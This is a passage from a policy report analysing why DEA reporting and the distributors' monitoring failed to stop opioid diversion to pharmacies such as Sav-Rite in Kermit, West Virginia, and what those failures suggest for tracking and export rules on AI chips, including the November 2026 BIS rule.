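| Sav-Rite No. 1, McKesson alone | 2006–2007 | 5.66 million | 2.83 million |
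| Rite Aid with the most, all suppliers | 2006–2016 | 2.66 million | 0.24 million |
| Rite Aid with the least, all suppliers | 2006–2016 | 1.48 million | 0.13 million |

Sav-Rite received roughly 8 to 14 times as much per year as the Rite Aids. In an average year, McKesson alone sent it more than the Rite Aid that bought the most received from all distributors over eleven years. The committee chose Kermit because it was extreme, and cautions that its case studies may not be typical of the distributors. But a reporting system that misses a case this extreme is unlikely to do better with subtler ones.

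McKesson could have spotted the excessive orders from the Sav-Rite pharmacy in its own sales records, without ARCOS. In 2007 it shipped Sav-Rite an average of 9,650 hydrocodone pills a day, 36 times the threshold of about 270 a day in its own monitoring programme. Its file on the pharmacy contained a single document, a declaration from the owner that he filled only legitimate prescriptions. McKesson told the DEA that it had reviewed all its customers under the programme, then kept supplying Sav-Rite with huge quantities for another five months.

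H.D. Smith, a smaller wholesaler, also appears to have supplied Sav-Rite with over 1.3 million pills in 2008, according to a letter quoted by the House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats. The committee's *E&C Continues to Expand Bipartisan Investigation into Alleged Pill Dumping* reports that another regional company, Miami-Luken, sent 5.7 million pills to Sav-Rite and a branch pharmacy between 2005 and 2011.

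A raid in 2009 forced the branch, Sav-Rite No. 2, to close. By then the DEA had good reason to suspect the owner, but it let him keep the registration of Sav-Rite No. 1 for more than two years, during which that pharmacy received another one to two million doses. A lack of information can hardly explain the DEA's delay after the raid.

### What makes an order suspicious?

The rule on suspicious orders sets no numerical threshold, so each company decides what order size is unusual and what pattern is normal. A company that compares each order only with the same customer's previous orders will never flag a pharmacy that orders 200,000 pills every month. The rule also did not require companies to explain why they thought an order was suspicious, which made the reports harder for the DEA to use.

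Many distributors turned the rule into a monthly limit for each customer and drug, so the number of orders that counted as suspicious depended on how high the company set the limit. In June 2008 Cardinal raised the hydrocodone limit of Hurley Drug, a pharmacy in Williamson, West Virginia, five times in two weeks. The limit ended up fifteen times higher, at 155,000 doses a month, and Cardinal's files contain no reason for any of the increases. Hurley apparently never reached the new limit in the nearly three years that it applied.

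The House committee found that distributors had very different ideas about what to file on West Virginia pharmacies.

| Distributor | Reports to the DEA about West Virginia |
|---|---|
| McKesson | None until 1 August 2013; over 10,000 by December 2017 |
| Cardinal | Company policy required reports from 2008, but it could not produce comprehensive records from before 2012 |
| AmerisourceBergen | Monthly copies of reports until mid-2007, without blocking the orders; then both blocked and reported them, with 792 in 2013 and three in 2016 |
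| Miami-Luken | At first, only the names of customers it had dropped; first report of an order over a monthly threshold in May 2014 |

McKesson's reports jumped from zero to thousands because the company changed how it applied the rule, not because its customers suddenly changed. In 2013 the DEA obtained a warrant to inspect a McKesson distribution centre in Colorado, and the company overhauled its monitoring programme the same year.

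Data from Missouri support the same point. *Fueling an Epidemic, Report Three*, written by the minority staff of the Senate's homeland security committee and published by Senator Claire McCaskill in July 2018, found that McKesson and AmerisourceBergen each shipped about 650 million opioid doses into the state between 2012 and 2017. McKesson reported 16,714 suspicious orders, about 75 times as many as the 224 AmerisourceBergen reported.

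It's hard to believe that one company's customers were 75 times as suspicious as the other's. According to Becker's ASC Review, AmerisourceBergen says it investigates every order its software flags instead of reporting them all. Becker's puts the number of its reports at 244 rather than the Senate's 224, but the difference is trivial here. The DEA could not tell from the counts whether the investigations were thorough. If they were, 224 reports could be more useful to the agency than 16,714, since officials would have fewer false alarms to sort through. If they were a formality, AmerisourceBergen was concealing thousands of warnings.

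A court ruling later made the duty somewhat clearer. Masters Pharmaceutical, a wholesaler in Ohio, had software that held orders unusual for the customer. Employees released many of these orders without a proper investigation, and edited or deleted others so that they would no longer trigger a hold. The DEA revoked the company's registration in 2015, and the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the decision in *Masters Pharmaceutical v. DEA* (2017). Under the ruling, an order is suspicious if it is unusual in any one of the listed ways, and the company must report it and may not ship it unless an investigation removes the suspicion.

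AmerisourceBergen's approach could be lawful under that ruling, provided the investigations were real. But the ruling did not define how large an order must be to count as unusual, and it came after most of the shipments the House committee studied.

### Where the reports went

The DEA set up a central database for suspicious orders in 2008. The inspector general found that it held reports from only eight of the roughly 1,400 companies required to report. All eight were there because the DEA had caught them breaking its rules and made them sign agreements to report directly to headquarters. The agreements lasted no more than five years, and only one company still had to report this way when the inspector general's staff interviewed the official in charge.

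The rule required the other companies to report to their local DEA office. Headquarters told the inspector general that the local offices kept those reports, but staff at several offices did not know they were supposed to keep them and could not find them. The DEA had not created a way to copy the reports into its central database, which local staff could not open until 2017.

Investigators can't use a report they can't find to detect diversion, or compare it with other companies' reports about the same pharmacy. The DEA could still accuse a distributor of failing to report, and most of its major cases against manufacturers and distributors relied heavily on suspicious order reports or their absence. So the reporting duty was of some use in punishing companies afterwards, but much less in finding diversion as it happened.

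ARCOS had better data, but the data arrived slowly. Some companies filed quarterly, so the DEA could wait a full year for a complete set. An official told the inspector general that he could not prepare the 2017 "targeting packages", which point local offices to pharmacies worth investigating, until sometime in 2018. A problem that began in 2018 would not show up until 2019.

ARCOS also left out as many as nine opioid compounds, found in more than 20 brands, because the DEA had decided in the 1970s to concentrate on the most dangerous categories. One of them was tramadol, which Florida medical examiners detected in 949 people who died of overdoses. Benzodiazepines, sedatives that are particularly dangerous when taken with opioids, were missing too.

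These gaps don't explain why reporting missed the diversion in Kermit. ARCOS covered hydrocodone and oxycodone, and the committee used its data to reconstruct the shipments. Sav-Rite's purchases were extraordinarily large for years, so even data that arrived a year late would have exposed them by 2007 or 2008.

A better explanation is that the DEA seldom searched the data for suspects. Before 2010 it used ARCOS mainly to strengthen cases against targets it had already found in other ways. It told the House committee that technical limits and errors in the data made it hard to generate leads. Headquarters did not start sending local offices sales trends and lists of the top pharmacy buyers until 2017.

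The DEA also had few people to follow up leads. In 2006 West Virginia was tied with New Mexico for the highest overdose death rate in the country, and the DEA had two diversion investigators in West Virginia. Elsewhere, investigators had to work through a yearly schedule of routine inspections, and headquarters judged each office by whether it finished. One manager described a campaign against pharmacies that dispensed large amounts of pills. It led 134 registrants to give up their registrations, but she felt her superiors did not appreciate it because it was not on the schedule.

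### Good customers and small fines

Suspicious customers were often among the distributors' largest. Sav-Rite was McKesson's third-largest buyer of hydrocodone and oxycodone in West Virginia between 2006 and 2017, based on only two years of purchases. The largest was Family Discount Pharmacy in Mount Gay-Shamrock, a community of fewer than 2,000 people. It was also Cardinal's top buyer in the state.

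McKesson appears to have dropped Family Discount for "compliance reasons" after 2007, but the pharmacy applied again in 2010. An employee in McKesson's regulatory department wrote, "I cannot see any reason we should be hesitant". The company set the pharmacy's hydrocodone limit at 31 times the level that would normally have required an explanation from a new customer. H.D. Smith took the pharmacy back in 2015, soon after two other wholesalers had dropped it.

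A distributor that refused a large order lost the sale, while the pharmacy could often get the pills from a competitor. This weakened the incentive to be strict, though it doesn't excuse the companies. An employee who wanted to refuse an order couldn't promise that doing so would prevent diversion.

Larger fines might have changed the distributors' calculation. The DEA took action against all three big distributors in 2007 and 2008. Two of them paid penalties, and both later paid again over similar failures. The table compares the penalties the government announced with each company's approximate annual revenue at the time.

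| Settlement | Penalty | Annual revenue | Equivalent in hours of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKesson, 2008 | $13.25 million | $102 billion | 1.1 |
| Cardinal, 2008 | $34 million | $91 billion | 3.3 |
| Cardinal, 2016 | $44 million | $130 billion | 3.0 |
| McKesson, 2017 | $150 million | $199 billion | 6.6 |

Comparing the fines with revenue understates their effect, because wholesalers keep only a small part of their revenue as profit. McKesson's net income in fiscal 2008 was about $990 million, so its first fine equaled around five days' profit. That is still small, and McKesson's later reporting suggests that the fine did little good. The Justice Department said when it announced the 2017 settlement that McKesson had processed more than 1.6 million orders for controlled substances in Colorado between June 2008 and May 2013 and had reported 16 as suspicious.

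Some settlements also suspended a company's right to ship controlled drugs from particular warehouses, which may have hurt the company more than the fine. The largest sums came from lawsuits by states and local governments. In 2022, long after the shipments in question, the three distributors finalised an agreement to pay up to $21 billion over 18 years.

### The fall in suspension orders

The DEA's strongest tool is the immediate suspension order, which immediately stops a doctor, pharmacy or company from handling controlled drugs. In less urgent cases, the DEA can issue an order to show cause, which starts a process that may end with the loss of the registration. The registrant can keep handling controlled drugs during that process. Between fiscal years 2010 and 2017, the head of the DEA took nearly ten months on average to make a final decision after a judge's recommendation.

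| Fiscal year | Immediate suspension orders | Orders to show cause |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 24 | 50 |
| 2009 | 28 | 74 |
| 2010 | 38 | 65 |
| 2011 | 59 | 65 |
| 2012 | 45 | 55 |
| 2013 | 14 | 43 |
| 2014 | 8 | 32 |
| 2015 | 5 | 62 |
| 2016 | 10 | 56 |
| 2017 | 6 | 79 |

The law that people often blame for the collapse in suspensions came too late to cause it. Congress passed the Ensuring Patient Access and Effective Drug Enforcement Act in April 2016, and the fall was largely over by 2013. In fiscal 2018, with the law in force, the DEA issued as many suspensions as in the previous three years combined, according to the House committee. The law may well have made suspensions harder to obtain, because it requires the DEA to show a substantial likelihood of an *immediate* threat of death, serious harm or drug abuse. A former acting head of the DEA told the inspector general that harm from a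 year earlier would no longer be enough.

Suspensions fell partly because two big operations against Florida pill mills ended. Florida accounted for 65 of the 142 suspensions in 2010 to 2012, but for only one of the 43 in the next five years. Outside Florida, the average still fell by about two-thirds, from about 26 a year to about eight.

Much of the rest seems to have come from inside the government. In 2012 a federal judge temporarily blocked a suspension of Cardinal because the DEA had not presented enough evidence. He allowed it after seeing the full case, and reportedly said the agency was "cutting corners". DEA lawyers then became more cautious and often wanted a medical expert before acting. Investigators resented this, and the former acting head described relations between the two groups as historically "toxic". Prosecutors also frequently asked the DEA to postpone suspensions so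 they could build criminal cases.

The DEA offered other reasons, including a nationwide decline in prescriptions and a rise in voluntary surrenders of registrations in the first few of those years. After the Missouri report, a spokesman told the News Tribune that the agency was opening about 1,500 cases and making about 2,000 arrests a year, and had increased its diversion squads from 46 in 2012 to 77. The DEA was still enforcing the law, but arrests take time to prepare, and a pharmacy under investigation can keep buying unless someone suspends it.

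### Who was in a position to know?

Distributors have long argued, correctly, that only the DEA could see what every supplier was selling to a pharmacy. This sometimes matters a great deal. If four wholesalers each set a limit of 50,000 doses a month and a pharmacy buys 40,000 from each, it receives 160,000 doses without exceeding any wholesaler's limit. Until 2018, when the DEA and then Congress gave distributors some access to pooled figures, a wholesaler had no reliable way to find out about the other three.

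The DEA told the House committee that, for reasons of due process, it does not inform distributors about customers that "may have engaged in improper behavior". Distributors also complained that they got little guidance or feedback on the reports they filed. AmerisourceBergen has also stressed the danger of withholding medicine from patients who need it. In a statement quoted by Legal Newsline, it said that distributors walk "a legal and ethical tightrope" between providing access to medicine and preventing diversion.

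The DEA answered that each company knew its own customers and had a legal duty to look into them. From 2005 it met with individual distributors and pointed out suspicious buying by their own customers. In 2006 and 2007 it sent all distributors three letters about their obligations. Distributors could also ask a pharmacy for its dispensing records, including which doctor wrote each prescription and how the patient paid.

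AmerisourceBergen had information of this kind about one customer, Westside Pharmacy. The company's file listed six "pain doctors" whose prescriptions the pharmacy filled. One was a four-hour round trip away and another eleven and a half hours. Five of the six later faced criminal charges or a federal investigation over their prescribing. The documents the company gave the committee contain no sign that it asked in 2011 why the pharmacy was filling prescriptions from so far away.

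In Kermit, the DEA's argument is stronger, because McKesson's deliveries alone were many times its own limit. Tug Valley Pharmacy in Williamson is a more mixed case. H.D. Smith could clearly see its monthly hydrocodone sales to the pharmacy rise from 19,100 to 224,400 doses within five months in 2007. AmerisourceBergen did what the rules intended when it reported 36 suspicious orders from the pharmacy in one month of 2009, investigated, and stopped selling to it.

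But Tug Valley had other suppliers. Miami-Luken sold the pharmacy 6.4 million pills between 2008 and 2015, and McKesson took it on as a customer in July 2015. The DEA had been receiving suspicious order reports about Tug Valley since 2008, and in 2015 it cited sales to the pharmacy in a case against a distributor, but it never issued a suspension or an order to show cause against the pharmacy. One company's vigilance achieved little because the DEA, which could have connected that company's reports with other distributors' sales, did not act on them.

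### The Huntington lawsuit

The courts still disagree about how much the distributors are to blame. In 2017 the city of Huntington, West Virginia, and surrounding Cabell County sued AmerisourceBergen, Cardinal and McKesson for creating a public nuisance, a legal wrong that harms a whole community. They wanted $2.5 billion for treatment and prevention. In 2022, after a trial, Judge David Faber ruled for the companies because he found they had acted in "good faith", according to JURIST's *Federal appeals court resurrects West Virginia opioid lawsuit* (2025).

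On appeal, the Fourth Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, asked West Virginia's highest court whether distributing a controlled substance can count as a public nuisance, explaining that a "no" would decide the case (*Order Certifying Question*, 2024). The state court declined to answer, so the Fourth Circuit decided the question itself. In October 2025 it ruled that state law allows such claims and sent the case back to Judge Faber. Carrier Management (2025) reports that he was to reconsider whether the companies should pay, given their alleged failure to stop suspicious orders.

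The distributors then argued that the appeals court had left the judge's original findings of fact intact (Mealey's, 2026, *Parties Debate State Of Public Nuisance Opioid Case After Remand*). On 19 November 2026 the judge ruled for them again. He wrote that the plaintiffs' theory was essentially that the volume of opioids was "in and of itself unreasonable", and found that the plaintiffs had not proved their case (Beck, 2026, *Cabell lawyers didn't prove opioid flood was a 'public nuisance,' judge rules*).

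The ruling concerns liability for a public nuisance, not whether the DEA had grounds to investigate. Shipment totals can be a very good reason to visit a pharmacy but not enough to win a lawsuit against its supplier. To win, the plaintiffs had to show what the companies did wrong, and they had much less evidence of this because suspicious order reports were missing and customer files were nearly empty.

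## Could the drug data have exposed the diversion, and what carries over to chips?

The opioid lawsuits also made the DEA's shipment records public. *Urban scaling of opioid analgesic sales in the United States* recounts that the *Washington Post* published records of oxycodone and hydrocodone sales in July 2019, after a court order. Until then, outsiders had only the DEA's own summaries, which give no location more specific than the first three digits of a zip code, according to *Dynamic Changes in the Distribution of Hydrocodone and Oxycodone in Florida*. The released records show sales to individual pharmacies. *Tracing Opioids Across the US* describes a fuller set, with 499,534,836 opioid shipments between 2006 and 2014.

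Economists have since used the records to study diversion, and their results help show what the DEA could have found with the data it already had. The agency could clearly have found the worst pharmacies. For many others, investigators would have had good leads but no proof, and far more leads than they had the staff to follow.

### Telling diversion from medicine

Spotting the pharmacy in Kermit needed no statistics. Most cases are harder, because a pharmacy with high sales may simply be next to a hospital. *Regulating quasi-legal markets* points out that the data cover only shipments. Analysts therefore look for an event that affects patients differently from people who misuse opioids.

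In *Retail Pharmacies and Drug Diversion during the Opioid Epidemic*, Janssen and Zhang (2023) found that independent pharmacies dispensed 39.1% more opioids than chain pharmacies, and 60.5% more OxyContin, a brand of oxycodone. In 2010, OxyContin's manufacturer made the pill harder to abuse, which reduced demand from people who misused it but not from patients. Janssen and Zhang used this change to estimate that nonmedical demand accounted for at least a third of the gap in OxyContin. They also found that independent pharmacies dispensed fewer opioids after becoming part of a chain, so location alone can't explain the difference.

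That result describes independent pharmacies as a group, so an investigator couldn't use it to decide which one to visit. In *Anatomy of Opioid Diversion*, Gui, Qin and Xiao (2025) try to identify individual pharmacies that divert opioids by measuring how sales at nearby pharmacies change when one closes. Patients can take their prescriptions to the next pharmacy, but people buying for misuse need one willing to serve them. Suppose a pharmacy that sold 100,000 pills a month closes, and its neighbours' sales rise by only 20,000. The 80,000 pills in lost sales suggest that many of its customers were not patients.

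In data from ten states for 2008 to 2010, total opioid shipments within five miles of a pharmacy fell by 5% after it closed, while shipments to its local rivals rose by only about 1%. Gui and colleagues combined the shipment data with hospital diagnoses of pain and addiction, travel distances and each pharmacy's past sales to model where medical and nonmedical customers shop. The model gives 8% of pharmacies a probability above 90% of selling opioids for nonmedical use. In Florida it identifies 581 pharmacies, or 14% of the state's total. It also implies that 51.5% of all opioids shipped in the ten states went to nonmedical use.

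The 51.5% depends heavily on the model's assumptions, since nobody went back to check the prescriptions. The model's estimates of the local black market did predict later opioid deaths, which is some evidence that they track real diversion. Even if half of the 581 Florida pharmacies on the list were innocent, the DEA would have needed years to act on the rest, because it issued only 65 suspension orders in the state in its three most active years there.

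### Did closing suppliers reduce the supply?

Leads are useful only if acting on them does some good. Donahoe, in *Supplier Enforcement and the Opioid Crisis*, matched all 540 publicly reported DEA enforcement actions between 2006 and 2014 to the shipment records. When the DEA shut a pharmacy, opioid supply in the county fell by 146% of what that pharmacy would have sold, so other pharmacies seem to have cut back too. Shutting a distributor reduced supply by only 38% of what it would have shipped, because many pharmacies switched to another distributor. But the riskiest pharmacies mostly failed to find a new supplier, and for them the reduction was 95%.

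Donahoe estimates that the 540 actions removed 973 million doses, about 4% of the national supply, and prevented 5,948 drug deaths. By that estimate, the average action removed 1.8 million doses and prevented 11 deaths. The total effect was small because the DEA acted rarely, and often not where the problem was worst. It kept its investigators in big cities, far from the parts of West Virginia, Kentucky and Tennessee that received some of the largest shipments.

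Enforcement can also push buyers elsewhere. In the American Economic Association's *Research Highlights Podcast*, the economist Soliman distinguishes buyers who move to another supplier from those who switch to a more harmful drug.

Some evidence suggests that buyers do go elsewhere. According to Gui and colleagues, Soliman found little change in opioid dispensing within 100 miles of a pharmacy crackdown, while the share of pharmacies there with suspicious shipments rose by 8%. Burton and Churchill found that when a state passed a law against pill mills, sales rose at pharmacies just across the border in states without one. Donahoe and Soliman could both be right if buyers drove out of the county, but Donahoe's national total, which is built from county-level effects, would then be too high.

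The studies disagree on whether users switch to more harmful drugs. Gui and colleagues simulated closing the ten most suspect pharmacies in every county. This cut diversion through pharmacies by more than a quarter, but growth in the black market offset over a third of the reduction in nonmedical users. Donahoe found no increase in heroin deaths after enforcement. However, the estimates can't rule out an increase up to about half as large as the fall in prescription opioid deaths, so some users may have switched.

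### The advantage of hindsight

These analysts had information that an investigator in 2008 lacked. Donahoe judged a pharmacy's risk partly by how closely it resembled pharmacies the DEA had already shut. In 2006 there were few such pharmacies to learn from, and a list based on them might have sent investigators back to the kinds of places where they were already working. Gui and colleagues' analysis depended on hospital records and a series of pharmacy closures, and Janssen and Zhang's depended on a manufacturer changing its drug.

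But hindsight doesn't excuse the failure to run simple comparisons. The DEA had told Congress that errors in the data made it hard to generate leads. Yet after the *Washington Post* removed repeated and empty records, its data still closely matched the DEA's summaries for Florida, with an r² of 0.98 (1 would be a perfect match). This suggests that the cleaning changed little, but it doesn't prove that the companies' reports were accurate, because both versions come from those same reports.

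Ranking pharmacies by purchases per resident, or against others in the same postal area, requires no model and no hindsight. Either ranking would have put Sav-Rite near the top for West Virginia. So the DEA only had to look at the data to find the most extreme pharmacies. To deal with the hundreds of less obvious ones, it would also have needed better methods and many more investigators.

### The SUPPORT Act and GAO's audit

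Congress tried to fix some of these failures in October 2018 with the SUPPORT Act, a broad law on opioids. The act required the DEA to build a central database for suspicious order reports within a year. It also required the agency to give manufacturers and distributors anonymised data on what their customers bought from other suppliers.

In February 2019 the DEA announced an improved lookup tool for more than 1,500 companies. A distributor could look up a prospective customer and see how many suppliers had sold to it in the latest six months of data, and how much each had sold. Wholesalers that each supplied part of a pharmacy's purchases could now find out the total.

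In the act, Congress also asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, to review how the DEA used its data. GAO's *Drug Control* (2020) lists several problems with the tool. Distributors with thousands of customers had to look them up one at a time, and each company had a single login. The tool also counted a distributor's warehouses as separate suppliers, which could make an honest pharmacy look as if it was shopping around. DEA officials were reluctant to add more detail because distributors might use it to study their competitors.

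GAO found that the DEA still used ARCOS mainly to help its local offices, which sent about 800 requests for analysis in 2018. In about 480 of these, the office wanted one company's reported sales and purchases checked against its trading partners' reports, usually for a scheduled inspection. DEA officials described only one analysis that used a computer algorithm, a quarterly comparison of the drugs bought in an area with the area's population.

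GAO suggested several other analyses that needed no new reporting. The DEA could look for companies that deleted many transactions or disposed of unusual amounts of drugs. It could check whether each company's sales and disposals accounted for everything it had acquired. With access to state prescription data, it could also look for places where shipments rose but prescriptions did not.

The DEA had received at least 1.5 million suspicious order reports electronically since 2014, but officials said they rarely got leads from them. Of the eight local offices GAO interviewed, two had opened criminal investigations in the past year mainly because of such a report, with two to four investigations in total. Many reports gave no reason for the suspicion or were based only on a fixed threshold. But one office called one company's reports "spot on" because they were detailed and the company had investigated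 the customer on site.

The new central database opened in October 2019, a day before the legal deadline, and required companies to give a reason for each report. But companies didn't have to use it and could still report by email, fax or phone. Some local offices kept the paper reports in accordion folders.

GAO has since closed all four of its recommendations as implemented. It says the Justice Department deployed a platform in February 2021 to show regional trends and outliers in opioid and stimulant sales, and that a portal sends leads to investigators. By May 2021 the DEA had also dealt with the lookup tool's limitations.

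These are real improvements, but GAO's published summary describes what the DEA built without reporting how much diversion it has caught. The DEA first proposed to measure success by counting the leads that started or supported a case. GAO objected that this measured output, although it later closed its recommendation on these measures too.

### Pooling the orders

Even with the lookup tool, each distributor has to decide for itself whether an order is suspicious. The *Distributor Settlement Agreement* (2022), the national settlement with the three big distributors, could eventually move that decision to a shared body. It requires the companies to fund a clearinghouse, an outside contractor that combines their records of every drug sale by customer, date and quantity. State officials can search the data without limit. Distributors can see a customer's total purchases, but not what each rival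 sold.

The agreement also bars distributors from shipping orders they report as suspicious. Each report must give a specific explanation, so "Order is of unusual size" is no longer enough.

A distributor that drops a pharmacy over diversion concerns must tell the clearinghouse within five business days. This might have helped with Family Discount and Tug Valley, which kept finding suppliers after others had dropped them. But the other distributors only have to *consider* dropping the pharmacy, and only if it buys nothing but controlled drugs from them. A pharmacy could avoid this requirement by also ordering drugs that aren't controlled, such as antibiotics.

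The Clearinghouse Advisory Panel's *Controlled Substance Data Clearinghouse Request for Proposal* (2022) scheduled the basic system for November 2023 and, tentatively, the addition of data from other distributors and pharmacies for February 2025. In a final phase, planned for November 2025, the clearinghouse would check each order before it shipped and tell the distributor whether to fill it. That would stop a pharmacy from hiding a large purchase by splitting it among the participating distributors.

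However, any of the three companies can opt out of the final phase, and distributors outside the settlement don't have to take part. The agreement states that the clearinghouse's analyses may therefore rest on incomplete data. The clearinghouse's funding is also modest. The three companies will pay a combined $7.5 million a year for two years and $3 million a year for the next eight. That totals $39 million, or about 0.2% of the $21 billion settlement, plus any costs of the final phase.

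It is unclear how much of the system is running. McKesson still describes the clearinghouse in the future tense on its website, though the page has no date.

Pooling may matter most where supply chains are complicated. In a study of ARCOS data, a one-unit increase across three measures of supply chain complexity was associated with a 16% increase in opioid dispensing (Medical Xpress, 2024). Attari, one of the researchers, said that pharmacies that wanted large shipments were "very smart about it". The direction of cause is uncertain, since a pharmacy that sells more may need more suppliers.

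### Serial numbers on medicine

Another law, the Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013, lets companies trace individual packages. It requires most prescription drug packages to carry a barcode containing a serial number, product code, lot number and expiry date. Each seller must send the buyer an electronic record of the packages in a shipment. The companies keep these records themselves, and regulators can ask them to trace a suspect package.

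The electronic system was due in November 2023, but the Food and Drug Administration delayed enforcement by a year and then granted exemptions with staggered end dates.

| Business | End of exemption |
|---|---|
| Manufacturers and repackagers | 27 May 2025 |
| Wholesale distributors | 27 August 2025 |
| Larger pharmacies | 27 November 2025 |
| Pharmacies with at most 25 full-time pharmacists and technicians | 27 November 2026 |

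The system works best against counterfeits. A fake bottle carries either a number the manufacturer never issued or a copy of another bottle's number, and a check can expose both. But the pills that went to Kermit would have passed every check, because they were genuine and the sellers and the buyer had licences. The tracing also stops once a pharmacy dispenses the drug to a patient.

A chip registry that relied on serial numbers alone would have the same weakness. If the allegations in the Supermicro-linked case are true, Company-1 bought genuine servers with genuine serial numbers, and a registry would have correctly listed Company-1 as the holder even while the servers were in China. Serial numbers become useful when someone finds a chip in the wrong place, because investigators can then look up its last lawful holder.

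### When the limits catch the wrong people

Stricter controls have also kept medicine from patients. The distributors agreed to use measures such as data-based ordering thresholds for ten years (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Many of the complaints about these controls concern buprenorphine, an opioid that doctors prescribe to treat opioid addiction. This type of treatment cuts patients' risk of death by more than half. Buprenorphine is involved in only 2% of opioid overdose deaths, almost always together with another substance.

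These figures come from *Addressing wholesale distributor barriers to buprenorphine access* (Varisco, Thornton and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 46 pharmacists in Texas, California and West Virginia. Distributors usually use an algorithm to set a pharmacy's limit based on its past dispensing, and the settlement forbids them to discuss the limit with the pharmacy. The secrecy stops pharmacies from ordering just below the limit, but honest pharmacists also have to guess how much they can order.

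One pharmacist in West Virginia said that a distributor had cut off the pharmacy's controlled drugs without warning. Another described a branch that shared a street corner with an addiction treatment centre. It hit its limit with two weeks left in the ordering period and ran out. The branch had a good reason to need so much, but the limit didn't allow for it. Some pharmacists restricted prescriptions from out-of-town patients to keep enough for their regular customers.

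Fear of investigation adds to the shortage. A California pharmacist said DEA officials had shown particular interest in buprenorphine during a random inspection, so it was "not what I want to be dispensing".

The interviews show how a limit can harm patients, but not how often. *Pharmacy Barriers to Receiving Buprenorphine Among Patients Undergoing Telemedicine Addiction Treatment* (Hendy, Hill and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 601 patients of one telemedicine practice. Nearly a third had gone without buprenorphine at some point in the past year because they couldn't fill a prescription, and a quarter of those had missed at least a week.

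However, only 15 of the 601 said the pharmacy couldn't order the drug because of an order limit or a backorder. Far more patients, 90, said the pharmacy didn't have enough in stock and had to order more. Worry about the limits may be one reason pharmacies stock so little, but stigma and insurance problems also keep patients from getting the drug. The limits therefore probably caused some of the missed doses, but not most.

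The secret caps may also affect patients with other conditions. The Daily Beast, citing Bloomberg, reports that the caps have made it hard for pharmacists to fill prescriptions for Adderall, which treats attention disorders, and Xanax, which treats anxiety.

### From pills to chips

The method that Gui and colleagues used might work for chips. Suppose BIS stops a reseller that claims to supply 20 data centres in Malaysia. Most real data centres should soon try to buy from someone else, so if other sellers see no new demand, the customers may never have existed. The test would be weaker than it is for pharmacies, because chip buyers may wait months for new stock or switch to another maker's chips. It would also require sellers to report both their sales and the orders they turn down.

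Timing matters more for chips than for drugs. Most of the drug companies and trade groups that GAO spoke to saw little value in reporting suspicious orders in real time. A pharmacists' representative said a single order is rarely large enough to matter, and that "trends don't happen in a day". That was true of pharmacies like Sav-Rite, but the surge of servers to China in the Supermicro-linked case allegedly took only about three weeks, so a quarterly report might have arrived after the last shipment had left.

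The table compares other features of the two markets.

| Feature | Opioids | AI chips | What it means for chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the sale | Patients consume the pills | Chips last for years | Easier: inspectors can recount them, if they also test that the machines work |
| Number and identity | About 55 million opioid shipments a year; serial numbers on packages, not pills | Far fewer units, each with its own number | Easier, although smugglers can copy numbers |
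| Final holder | Nearly always a US pharmacy, hospital or doctor with a DEA registration to lose | Often a foreign company, sometimes a shell | Harder: US officials need another government's cooperation to inspect |
| Visible harm | Overdose deaths appear in local records and show where to look | No local record of harm | Harder: a region full of diverted chips may look normal |
| Normal demand | Population and nearby pharmacies give a rough guide | A new data centre can lawfully go from no chips to thousands | Harder: a large order says less by itself |
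| Changing suppliers | Pharmacies dropped by one distributor went to another | Rejected buyers can try the next seller | Similar: sellers need to share refusals |
| Sellers' incentives | Suspicious pharmacies were often among the best customers | Company-1 became one of Supermicro's largest customers | Similar: sellers lose money by asking questions |
| Cost of a false alarm | Patients may go without treatment | Companies face delays and lost business | Usually less serious, so regulators can afford to check more buyers |

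## What must companies report about AI chips today, and what should they report?

Unlike opioid manufacturers and wholesalers, chip companies do not have to report their sales to one federal database. US law requires them to keep records and apply for licences, and since 19 November 2026 it has also required them to report certain sales that need no licence. BIS can therefore see parts of a chip's route, but rarely all of it.

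### Records, declarations and licences

The Export Administration Regulations, BIS's main rulebook, require companies to keep their records of an export or reexport for five years and produce them when the agency asks. These records help investigators who already have a suspect but rarely help them find one, because the invoices stay in the seller's files until someone asks for them.

An exporter shipping chips from the United States must normally also file an electronic declaration of the goods, their value and their recipient. A server shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan to a customer in Malaysia doesn't need this declaration, and neither does its resale within Malaysia. The declaration may also be false, as in Operation Gatekeeper.

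A licence application gives BIS more information before the goods leave. The seller has to name the end user and the intended use, and BIS can approve the sale on conditions, such as later reports on where the items are. These conditions now matter more for China because BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain advanced chips. Licensed sales also make smuggled chips harder to recognise. Once some H200s are in China lawfully, finding one in a Chinese data centre doesn't show that it was smuggled until someone checks its serial number against the licensed shipments.

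At the start of the supply chain, BIS's rule *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) improved reporting on the newer customers of foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. This might expose a front company that orders chips from a foundry under a false name, but it would not expose a reseller who buys finished servers several steps later.

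For a year and a half, the written law required far more than BIS enforced. As late as June 2026, *§ 742.6 Regional stability* in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, still required a licence to send the most capable chips "to or within any destination worldwide". The requirement was left over from the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce. Enforcement would have given BIS licence applications for many more foreign sales. The November 2026 rule formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule.

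### The November 2026 rule

BIS issued the November rule, but its press release attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council (BIS, 2026). The rule is an "interim final" rule, which lets the Commerce Department skip much of the normal rulemaking process (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). It already binds companies, but they can comment until 19 January 2027, so the details may change.

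The rule's new licence requirement covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and the Commerce Secretary can add more countries. In most of the smuggling cases prosecutors have described, one of the four Southeast Asian countries was a stop on the way to China or the place where a supposed customer was based.

If the rule had been in force, the exporters in these cases would have had to name an end user to BIS before shipping. They could still have given a false name, as they allegedly did to their suppliers, but BIS would have had a chance to check it. Smugglers can also avoid the five countries, for example by shipping through Japan, as reportedly happened with some servers in the Taiwanese case.

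The requirement excludes sales to US-headquartered companies and their subsidiaries, as long as someone reports the sale. According to Morrison Foerster, the company that passes the chips on (the exporter, reexporter or transferor) must report it, not the recipient.

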